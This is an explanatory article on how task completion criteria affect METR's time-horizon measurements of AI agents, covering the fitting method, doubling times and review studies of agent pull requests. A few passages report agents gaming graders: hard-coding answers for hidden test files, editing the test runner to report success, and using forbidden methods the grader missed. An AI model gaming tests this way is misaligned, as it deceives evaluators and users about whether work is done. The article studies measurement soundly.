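# How task completion criteria change the measured time horizons of AI agents

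## What a time horizon measures and what can count as a finished task

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, which is 50% unless stated otherwise. Task length is the time the task takes a skilled person. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools (such as a command line) and lets it work through many steps in a loop. An agent with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones.

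METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method and the first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used human working time because it can place very weak and very strong models on the same scale. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, rarely can, because new models soon solve nearly all of it, and scores on different benchmarks have no clear relation to each other. They estimated that GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds and that OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain-language post on the same work, adds that task length should matter because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any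 single action.

The chart of time horizons against release dates now has a large audience outside research. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development from people including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Each point on the chart is based on about a thousand judgments of whether an attempt finished its task. The rule for making these judgments is called the completion criterion, and more than one rule is reasonable.

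### How METR arrives at the number

Measuring a time horizon starts with a collection of tasks, each with written instructions, any files it needs, and a scoring function, which is a program that marks the result. The 2025 collection held 170 tasks. The shortest were questions that a programmer answers in seconds, such as which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task was to write graphics processor code that made an existing tool for testing trading strategies thirty times faster.

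METR then pays people to do the same tasks and records how long they take. Most are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and earn bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, they set the human baseline time to the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average suited to times that differ by multiples. For 21 tasks they had no usable human attempt and estimated the time themselves.

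The completion criterion affects the measurement before any AI model has run, because the scoring function later used to mark the agents also determines which human attempts enter the average. On the two suites of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR left the failures out. Kwa and colleagues defend this because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to a model. They lacked the expertise, got bored, or gave up early because the pay scheme made it profitable to move on. Kwa and colleagues also concede that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the time horizons of AI models by 28 to 47%. Fitting the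 same curve to the human contractors as to the models gives the contractors a time horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours a task. Kwa and colleagues regard that figure as artificially low, for the same reasons they give for excluding failed attempts.

In the 2025 paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times; METR has since settled on six. Each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the agent's probability of success as a function of the logarithm of human baseline time. On this scale, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. When many tasks are variants of one another, METR gives each less weight so that a large family of similar puzzles does not dominate the fit. The time horizon is the human baseline time at which the curve crosses 50%. The time at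 which it crosses 80% is four to six times shorter, so an agent with a two-hour time horizon can't be relied on to complete two-hour tasks every time.

The logarithmic scale is an assumption, and it fits some ranges of task length better than others. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty for AI, and found it close to a straight line on that scale except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains on the chart.

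### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, expressed as the time those tasks take people. It does not measure how long an agent can run. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its running figures, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and the time they take does not enter the calculation. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the last one.

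The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that an agent passes at very different rates. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and found that GPT-5 passed about a third of them on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon does not measure how much of a person's job an agent can do, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day's work in an office. The tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and a checkable result, and none requires talking to a colleague. The people in the human comparison are also more like freelancers on their first morning than employees who know the project. Kwa and colleagues measured that difference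 on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code bases. The maintainers resolved them 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

### The task suites and how each one is scored

The original 170 tasks come from three suites. The shortest are the 66 in SWAA, or "software atomic actions", which are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds. Most are multiple-choice questions, such as which file is most likely to contain a password or which team should look into an alert. Others involve filling in one missing word of code or doing a piece of arithmetic. Each task has a right answer, which the grader checks for. METR's staff timed themselves doing these tasks on a purpose-built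 web page, because the ordinary set-up adds seconds of delay that would distort the timing of a two-second task. They also removed five questions that more than one staff member had got wrong.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks, from a minute to about 30 hours long. Its scoring functions return a number between 0 and 1, and many return only 0 or 1. For the rest, METR sets a threshold by hand, equal to the target score that the human contractors were trying to reach, and counts any score at or above it as a pass. RE-Bench, the third suite, consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering that have no clear point of completion. One task is to make a piece of graphics-processor code run as fast as possible, and another is to tune a small language model into a good chatbot, as judged by a second language model. METR gave human experts eight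 hours on each task. The pass mark is the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours.

These thresholds define completion differently. An agent succeeds on HCAST when it reaches a target set in advance, and on RE-Bench when it does as well as the average expert did in a day. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised that threshold. On both benchmarks, an agent that falls just short gets the same zero as one that never started.

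All three suites use automated graders. A program in the task's environment scores the work, and no person reviews it as a customer or colleague would. Kwa and colleagues list this first among the differences between their tasks and real ones, because requiring a machine-readable result makes tasks less open-ended and leaves less room for judgment. The grader can also miss violations. One RE-Bench task forbids certain programming methods, and models sometimes used them in a roundabout way that the grader could not detect. Kwa and colleagues judged the effect on their results to be negligible.

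In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised collection of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, dropped 15 and altered 53, generally because the instructions confused people, the scoring had errors, or an agent could too easily score points without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Measurements at the top of the scale are therefore the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR had added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

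METR's remedy was a new collection of longer tasks, TH2, which it introduced in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An automated grader cannot score some of the work in the update. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. The models did much worse at this than at coding.

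### The published doubling times

To estimate the rate of progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for models released from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Time Horizon 1.1 gave 131 days, about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. The November 2026 update gives about 3.6 months.

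The period and the tasks in this series changed along with the models, so the series is not a plain record of acceleration. METR published enough detail on version 1.1 to separate the effects of the period and the tasks. The doubling time since 2019 is almost the same with either task collection, at 196 days (METR carried over the old estimates for the earliest models). Restricting the old collection to models since 2023 lowers it to 165 days, and switching to the new collection lowers it to 131. A little less than half of the fall thus comes from the later starting year, and the rest mostly from the revised task list. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models themselves had not changed.

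Estimates of how long tasks take humans can also change the slope of the trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from well-known open-source projects, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, against 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the time estimates are responsible, because the annotators who rated SWE-bench tasks imagined an engineer already familiar with the code and underestimated the easiest tasks the most.

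Within METR's own data, the doubling time is nonetheless more robust than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. All of these analyses vary the tasks or the human times but still define success by the automated grader's verdict.

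### From passing tests to staying in use

An invented task makes the alternatives easier to see. Suppose an open-source library, code that anyone may read and reuse, loads tables of numbers from text files. German users write 3,5 where Americans write 3.5, and one of them asks for an option to read the comma as a decimal mark. Normally, a volunteer would write the change and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change to the code base. A maintainer, who helps decide what enters the project, would review it, ask for corrections and eventually merge it into the main code. If this happened some years ago, the merged change is the golden patch, a reference solution. To turn the episode into a benchmark task, a designer restores the code base to its state before the change, gives the agent the user's request and withholds a set of tests.

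The most lenient criterion is that the agent's code passes those hidden tests. Here they might load five small files and check that the right numbers come out. The tests take little effort to run and give the same result every time, but they can't detect errors in cases the five files leave out. If the new code garbles "1.234,5", where the full stop separates thousands, and no test contains such a number, the result is a false pass, meaning the grader accepts work that is not good.

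A second criterion requires the agent to pass without cheating, which means without exploiting the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. An agent might find the five files on the disk and write code that recognises them and returns the expected numbers, or it might alter the program that runs the tests so that it always reports success. In both cases the grader records a pass, but the German user still has no working option. Someone has to read what the agent did to catch this. METR does a version of this by flagging suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, then having several people review them and correct the scores. Its published figures therefore rely on both hidden tests and a search for cheating.

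The third criterion adds the other things programmers expect of finished work: a manual entry so that users can find the option, new tests so that a later change does not break it unnoticed, and names and layout that match the rest of the library. These additions do not change how the five files load, but a person needs more time to supply them, so a stricter criterion can lengthen the human baseline time as well as lower the agent's success rate.

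A task can also count as finished when a maintainer would merge the change. Maintainers consider things that no checklist fully covers, such as whether the option belongs in this part of the library, whether it slows down the loading of every other file, and whether the project wants to support it for the next ten years. For issues from METR's own code base, Kwa and colleagues had maintainers give 1 to a change they could merge as it stood, 0.75 to one with trivial blemishes that they could still merge, 0.25 to one that needed minor corrections first, and 0 to one that needed a fundamental rewrite. With such a scale, it matters a good deal where a study draws the line between pass and fail. A change that needs ten minutes of correction fails if the test is whether it can be merged today, but comes close to passing if the test is how much work it saved. People do not always produce a mergeable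 change either. For example, one contractor spent 113 minutes on an issue and scored 0.25.

The strictest criterion is that the project releases the feature and people keep using it. It is the only criterion that depends on what happens after the agent stops work. Applying it takes weeks or months, and the result depends on more than the quality of the work. Maintainers may remove a good feature because they have redesigned the rest of the library, and a poor feature may survive for years because nobody has looked at its code.

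The criteria get stricter in this order, but work that meets a stricter criterion can still fail a looser one. Suppose the golden patch named a new option "decimal_mark" and the hidden tests use that name, but the user's request never mentioned a name. An agent that calls its option "decimal" fails every test, even though a maintainer might merge its work. This is a false fail, in which the grader rejects good work. A project may likewise merge a useful change that lacks an entry in the manual and write the entry later. Replacing tests with a reviewer therefore removes some of an agent's successes and adds others, and the net effect depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the agent.

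## How a stricter criterion changes the fitted number

The curve that METR fits to each model's results has two parameters. If t is the human time for a task, the probability that the agent completes it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the fraction is one half when t equals h. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds are (h/t)^b, so they equal 1 at the time horizon and shrink by a factor of 2^b each time the task length doubles.

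METR (2026), a research note on the assumptions behind METR's curve, gives the horizon for any other success rate q as h × (1/q − 1)^(1/b). For 80%, the term in the first brackets is one quarter. A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of h = 60 minutes and b = 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 60 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or about 12 minutes. A fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical of METR's data, where the gaps correspond to values of b between about 0.77 and 1.

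Suppose these figures come from hidden tests, and reviewers then check the work that passed. The effect on the time horizon depends on how much of that work the reviewers reject and whether they reject a larger share of it on long tasks than on short ones.

### Two patterns of rejection

In the simplest case, reviewers accept the same share, a, of passing work at every task length. The agent's success rate then becomes a × p(t), and its new 50% horizon is h × (2a − 1)^(1/b). The results for the invented agent are below.

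| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes |
| 80% | 33 minutes |
| 70% | 21 minutes |
| 60% | 9 minutes |
| 50% | none |

When reviewers accept 70% of the work that passes the tests, the agent has to pass 71% of the time for half of its work to be accepted, and it does that only on tasks of 21 minutes or less. Success falls slowly with task length, so raising the pass rate from 50% to 71% requires much shorter tasks. At 50% acceptance, no task is short enough, because reviewers reject half of the agent's work even where it always passes the tests. The 80% horizon drops from 12 minutes to about 5 when reviewers accept 90% of passing work, and it no longer exists when they accept 80%.

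The size of the reduction also depends on b. With 70% acceptance, the horizon would be 24 minutes for b = 1 and 18 minutes for b = 0.77, so the horizon remains somewhat uncertain across the ordinary range of slopes in METR's data, even when the acceptance rate is known exactly. Reviewers can also accept work that the tests wrongly failed. If they accept 70% of the passes and 10% of the failures, the invented agent's horizon is 27 minutes instead of 21.

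A different pattern of rejection divides the odds of success by the same number at every task length. Dividing them by 4 shortens the time horizon from 60 minutes to 12. That equals the 80% horizon under the tests alone, because 80% success means odds of 4 to 1, and dividing those odds by 4 makes them even. The whole curve shifts toward shorter tasks and keeps its shape. The 80% horizon also becomes five times shorter, falling from 12 minutes to 2.4. The success rate has no ceiling, because the agent still succeeds at very short tasks almost every time.

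This means that reviewers accept a smaller share of passing work as tasks get longer, falling from 92% on one-minute tasks to 40% on one-hour tasks and 30% on four-hour tasks. Real reviewers could plausibly follow this pattern or accept the same share at every task length. A maintainer who insists on a manual entry may reject short and long changes equally often, but a day's work is more likely to contain a bad design decision than five minutes' work. A single acceptance rate for a whole study can't distinguish the two patterns, so converting it into a time horizon requires either acceptance rates by task length or an assumption about them.

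### Why the fit gives a number when no horizon exists

METR's fitted curve always approaches 100% success on very short tasks and 0% on very long ones, so it must cross 50% somewhere. If reviewers impose a ceiling on the success rate, there may be no task length at which the agent actually succeeds 50% of the time.

If reviewers accept half of the invented agent's passing work, it succeeds on 38% of 15-minute tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate can't reach 50% at any task length, because reviewers reject half of the work that passes. But the only curve of METR's form that fits both results crosses 50% at 6.4 minutes, less than half the length of the shortest task tried. That curve predicts 74% success on one-minute tasks, where the true rate is 49%. If one-second tasks replace the 15-minute ones, the crossing moves to just under a second. The fitted time horizon changes by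 a factor of several hundred, even though the agent and the reviewers are the same.

METR's actual results show a milder version of this problem. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep curve would make those failures nearly impossible, so the fitted curve is flatter. To test this effect, METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this only improved the model's results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A stricter criterion can therefore raise the fitted 50% horizon if most of the failures it adds are on short tasks.

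METR tried about a dozen other curves, including one with a ceiling at 99.5% and several with no fixed shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A ceiling of 70% or 60% would distort an ordinary fit far more. An analyst who expects such a ceiling can add it to the curve as a third parameter. The analyst can also check whether the agent's observed success rate is above 50% at some task lengths and below 50% at others. If the rate is below 50% at every length, the fitted horizon is an extrapolation.

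The number of tasks near the crossing also matters. shash42 (2025) points out in *How to game the METR plot* that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's collection had only 14 tasks. A reviewer who rejected an agent's work on three of them would change the outcome for about a fifth of the tasks that most affect where the crossing falls.

### Level and trend

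METR fits its trend line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down without changing the doubling time. If reviewers accept 70% of passing work from every model, and b is the same for every model, each time horizon falls to about a third of its former value. With a doubling time of four months, the stricter horizon reaches any given length about six months after the looser one.

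A stricter criterion changes the doubling time if the ratio between the horizons under the two criteria changes over time. Suppose both horizons start at one hour, and the horizon under tests doubles every four months while the horizon under review doubles every six. After two years, the horizon is 64 hours under tests and 16 hours under review. The ratio between them has doubled each year.

Such a divergence can arise if newer models' work passes tests but reviewers accept it less often. If the horizon of the invented agent's successors doubles every four months under tests while their acceptance rate falls from 80% to 60% over two years, their horizon under review grows only 18-fold, a doubling time of just under six months. If the acceptance rate instead rises from 60% to 80%, the horizon under review grows about 230-fold and doubles roughly every three months.

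The trend can also change when reviewers treat all models alike. Suppose review cuts the odds of success by an additional quarter each time the task length doubles. As models improve, their 50% point moves to longer tasks, where the cut is deeper, so a doubling time of four months under tests becomes six months under review. In general, if review divides the odds by an amount proportional to t^g, the doubling time grows by a factor of 1 + g/b. In this example, g is 0.43, half of b. How acceptance varies with task length therefore affects the trend as well as the level, and a study that re-grades the work of only one or two models can still provide evidence about the trend if its tasks vary enough in length.

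A criterion can also make progress look faster. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the greatest task length at which it is more reliable than METR's human contractors. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Much of the difference comes from the shapes of the two success curves. Success falls with task length for both people and models, but more slowly for people, so the curves cross at a shallow angle and a small improvement in the model moves the crossing a long way. For instance, slopes of 0.86 for the model and 0.62 for people would make the task length at the crossing double 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon. The human curve is also a weak standard, because it includes the contractors' abandoned attempts.

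### Requiring a higher success rate

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% is the best-studied way to make the criterion stricter. Kwa and colleagues found that this barely changed the trend, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. They did not report horizons at 95% or above because they had too few tasks to measure them with confidence.

This result is weaker evidence about other criteria than it may seem, because both horizons come from the same two fitted parameters and the same automated graders. If b is the same for all models, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so their doubling times must be equal. In METR's comparison of curves, the version with a common b best predicted results on unseen tasks, so we should expect roughly equal doubling times. Reviewers' verdicts add new information about the work, and the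 formula does not require horizons based on them to follow the same trend.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation for the agreement based on survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where minutes are measured by how long the task takes a human. This could happen if, for example, a long task consists of many small steps that all have to go right. The success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon would be the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks.

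Under this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Halving the hazard rate doubles all these horizons, so the doubling time is the same at every level of reliability. Using the seven-month doubling time current at the time, Ord calculated that the 80% horizon would reach a given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after the 50% horizon.

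The measured ratio for a single model is too uncertain to confirm the prediction. Ord used METR's early figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which give a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's March 2026 figures for the same model as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. METR had just removed a penalty term that made all the fitted curves too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons, and its removal may explain part of the change.

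Ord later abandoned the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, k, which is below 1 when the hazard rate falls during a task. Hamilton found k values of around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. METR's own curve, known in survival analysis as log-logistic, fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The choice of curve matters little near the 50% point but a great deal far from it, as three curves with the same 50% horizon of 60 minutes show.

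| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 52 seconds |
| METR's curve, b = 0.86 | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | 17 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves disagree even more when fitted to METR's data, where their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon, although much useful work needs that level of reliability. The 50% horizon depends less on the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential and logistic curves gave similar horizons and much the same ranking of models on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming.

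A falling curve also can't show how the hazard rate changes within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve with b at or below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazard rates. The agent completes mainly the long tasks that have a low rate, so the average rate appears to fall with length even though it stays constant within each task. Rising hazard rates within each task could produce the same curve. Hamilton's result is therefore compatible with agents that make more errors the longer they work.

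Zhao's remedy is to compare repeated attempts at the same task, which in effect applies another strict criterion, that the agent must succeed every time. If hazard rates were constant within tasks, the 50% horizon for four successes out of four would be shorter than the horizon for one attempt by a factor of four. Zhao cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that puts the actual factor at about 2.3 to 2.4. Zhao finds no clear evidence of a declining hazard rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the evidence favors a rising rate, given several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In the second release, this result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with timed human attempts.

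If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for the invented agent, requiring four successes in four attempts would cut its horizon from 60 minutes to under 9. The actual reduction is much smaller because agents tend to pass or fail the same task consistently. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

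This consistency makes "80% reliable" ambiguous. It can mean that the agent completes 80% of all tasks of a given length, or that it succeeds in 80% of attempts at a typical task of that length. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss uses a model that lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The distinction matters to a company choosing which jobs to hand to an agent, because an agent that reliably does four out of five kinds of job is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably at a fifth of all its work.

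### What a ratio of time horizons means

When review makes a horizon three times shorter, the size of the loss in ability depends on where on the scale the drop happens. Analysing 228 tasks and 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required all the models to share its shape. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a stretch that covers most of the worked example's drop from 60 minutes to 9.

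As an exaggerated example, suppose that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all equally difficult, and that an agent passes 55% of them at every length. Its 50% horizon is somewhat above 30 minutes. If reviewers reject one passing attempt in ten, its success rate in this range drops to 49.5% and its horizon falls below 2 minutes. This mild change in grading makes the horizon at least 15 times shorter. Where the success rate falls more steeply with task length, the same change would shorten the horizon by perhaps a quarter.

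The effect is visible in the real estimates, where the new curve most changed the horizons of six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian also compared success rates at fixed task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. At all of these lengths, the step from a model with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon was much smaller than other steps on the chart. The same comparison would work for two completion criteria. A table of success rates at one minute, 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, under tests and under review, would show how much less work counts as complete under the stricter criterion, without turning a small difference into a large ratio.

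For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline nearly coincide, so a ratio between two horizons of several hours is easier to interpret. This may not hold for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off or rise sharply beyond the present range of about 30 hours, and a straight-line fit would not show the change.

### The criterion also sets the human clock

So far the stricter criterion has changed only the agent's success rate. If a finished task also needs documentation, new tests and a round of review, the human baseline has to include the time they take.

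If the extra work makes every task take a human 50% longer, the horizon also grows by 50%, because it is measured in human time. The hypothetical agent with 70% acceptance then has a horizon of 31 minutes, compared with 21 minutes when the human times leave out the extra work. Neither number is wrong, but the 21-minute figure overstates the effect of the criterion because it holds the agent to a stricter standard than the human.

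Adding a fixed amount of time to every task also changes the trend. If paperwork adds 20 minutes to each task and agents handle it without trouble, a model with a 10-minute horizon moves to 30 minutes, and one with a 640-minute horizon moves to 660. The 64-fold improvement between them becomes 22-fold. If the two models are two years apart, the doubling time rises from 4 months to 5.4, although neither model has changed.

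The human times are uncertain even under METR's present criterion. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks probably have the largest overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. In an earlier note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that timing people differently could shift horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. A criterion that includes review would add to these uncertainties, because the time it takes to satisfy a maintainer depends on the maintainer as well as the person who wrote the change.

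People would also fail more often under a stricter criterion, which would probably increase ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts. That correction already raises the models' horizons by at least 28%. In the same reanalysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%.

The stability of the doubling time in that reanalysis depends on METR not having given its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not check this and has asked METR for the data. If more skilled people did the harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than the people who timed the short ones would have taken. The horizons of recent models would then be too low by more than those of older models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. The problem could be worse for work that has to pass review,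 because the people best able to finish a long change to a maintainer's satisfaction are often the maintainers.

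## Experiments that grade the same agent work by tests and by reviewers

The acceptance rates in the examples above are invented. To measure a real rate, researchers need agent work that an automated grader has already scored, and people who will review it as they would a colleague's. METR has done this twice with changes to open-source software, in a small pilot in 2025 and a larger study with project maintainers in 2026.

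### The 2025 pilot

In early 2025, METR measured a time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But in a METR experiment from the same period, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though many of their tasks took about an hour. METR suspected that automated graders were giving models credit for work that developers could not use without changes.

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, tests this idea on 18 issues from the same experiment. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library for numerical computing, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic scaffold, worked from the written issue. METR then checked the model's code with the original authors' tests, which the model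 had not seen.

The model passed the tests 38% of the time (95% interval: ±19 points). The formula from the previous section predicts about 44% for a model with a one-hour horizon on tasks of that length. Judged by the tests alone, the model did about as well as expected from its time horizon.

METR's staff then reviewed one submission for each of 15 issues, looking for five kinds of problem. They judged that none could be merged as submitted, including the four that had passed the tests.

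| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style rules or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

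Apart from core functionality, the problems were about as common in passing submissions as in failing ones, though four submissions are too few for a close comparison. All 15 submissions had at least three of the five problems.

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The model's code passed the tests and behaved exactly like the human version. But it did not use the library's existing counting function, repeated unnecessary checks on its inputs, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to bring it up to standard.

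The average repair took an estimated 26 minutes for the four submissions that passed the tests and 42 minutes for all 15, though METR describes these estimates as very rough. By these estimates, repairing a passing submission took about a third of the time the original developer had needed, so the model had done useful work even though no submission met the reviewers' criterion.

Four passing submissions are weak evidence about an acceptance rate. If reviewers accepted half of such work, they would still reject all four about 6% of the time. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter rules on tests and documentation than most software projects have. The reviewers were METR's own staff, who compared each submission with the merged human version but did not maintain either project.

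### The 2026 study with maintainers

For a study published in March, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which covers 12 projects. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews as high quality.

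The work under review came from earlier runs by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project in its historical state. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, where such projects normally review code. They accepted each change or requested revisions, gave their main reason, rated its progress toward being mergeable, and estimated how long they would have taken to write it properly themselves.

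METR did not tell the maintainers where any change came from, and mixed in 47 golden patches, a random half of the original human changes. The blinding was imperfect because the projects had merged the golden patches years before, so a maintainer might recognise one, and because code written by AI often has a recognisable style.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI pull requests, of which 265 had passed the tests: 30 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 by Claude Opus 4, 61 by GPT-5 and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main analysis, METR counted every pull request that failed the tests as rejected, without a review. The other 31 reviewed pull requests appear to be the failing ones that METR used to check this assumption. They covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one of them. If that rate holds generally, counting such work as accepted would add less than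 two percentage points to the average merge rate, but the 31 were not a random sample.

Two conditions differed from ordinary review. Projects normally run automatic checks for style errors and broken tests on every proposed change, but these checks do not work on an old copy of a project. The maintainers therefore reviewed the changes without them, knowing only that the changes had passed some automated grader. METR also asked them to ignore whether a change came with new tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This favored the AI models, since all four passing submissions in the pilot lacked adequate tests.

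### How much passing work the maintainers rejected

The maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches, although their projects had previously merged all of them. Some rejections therefore reflect differences between reviewers, or between past and present standards, and maintainers would presumably reject some good AI work for the same reasons. METR's golden-baseline adjustment accounts for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted score of 50%, and one that matches the golden patches' 68% gets 100%.

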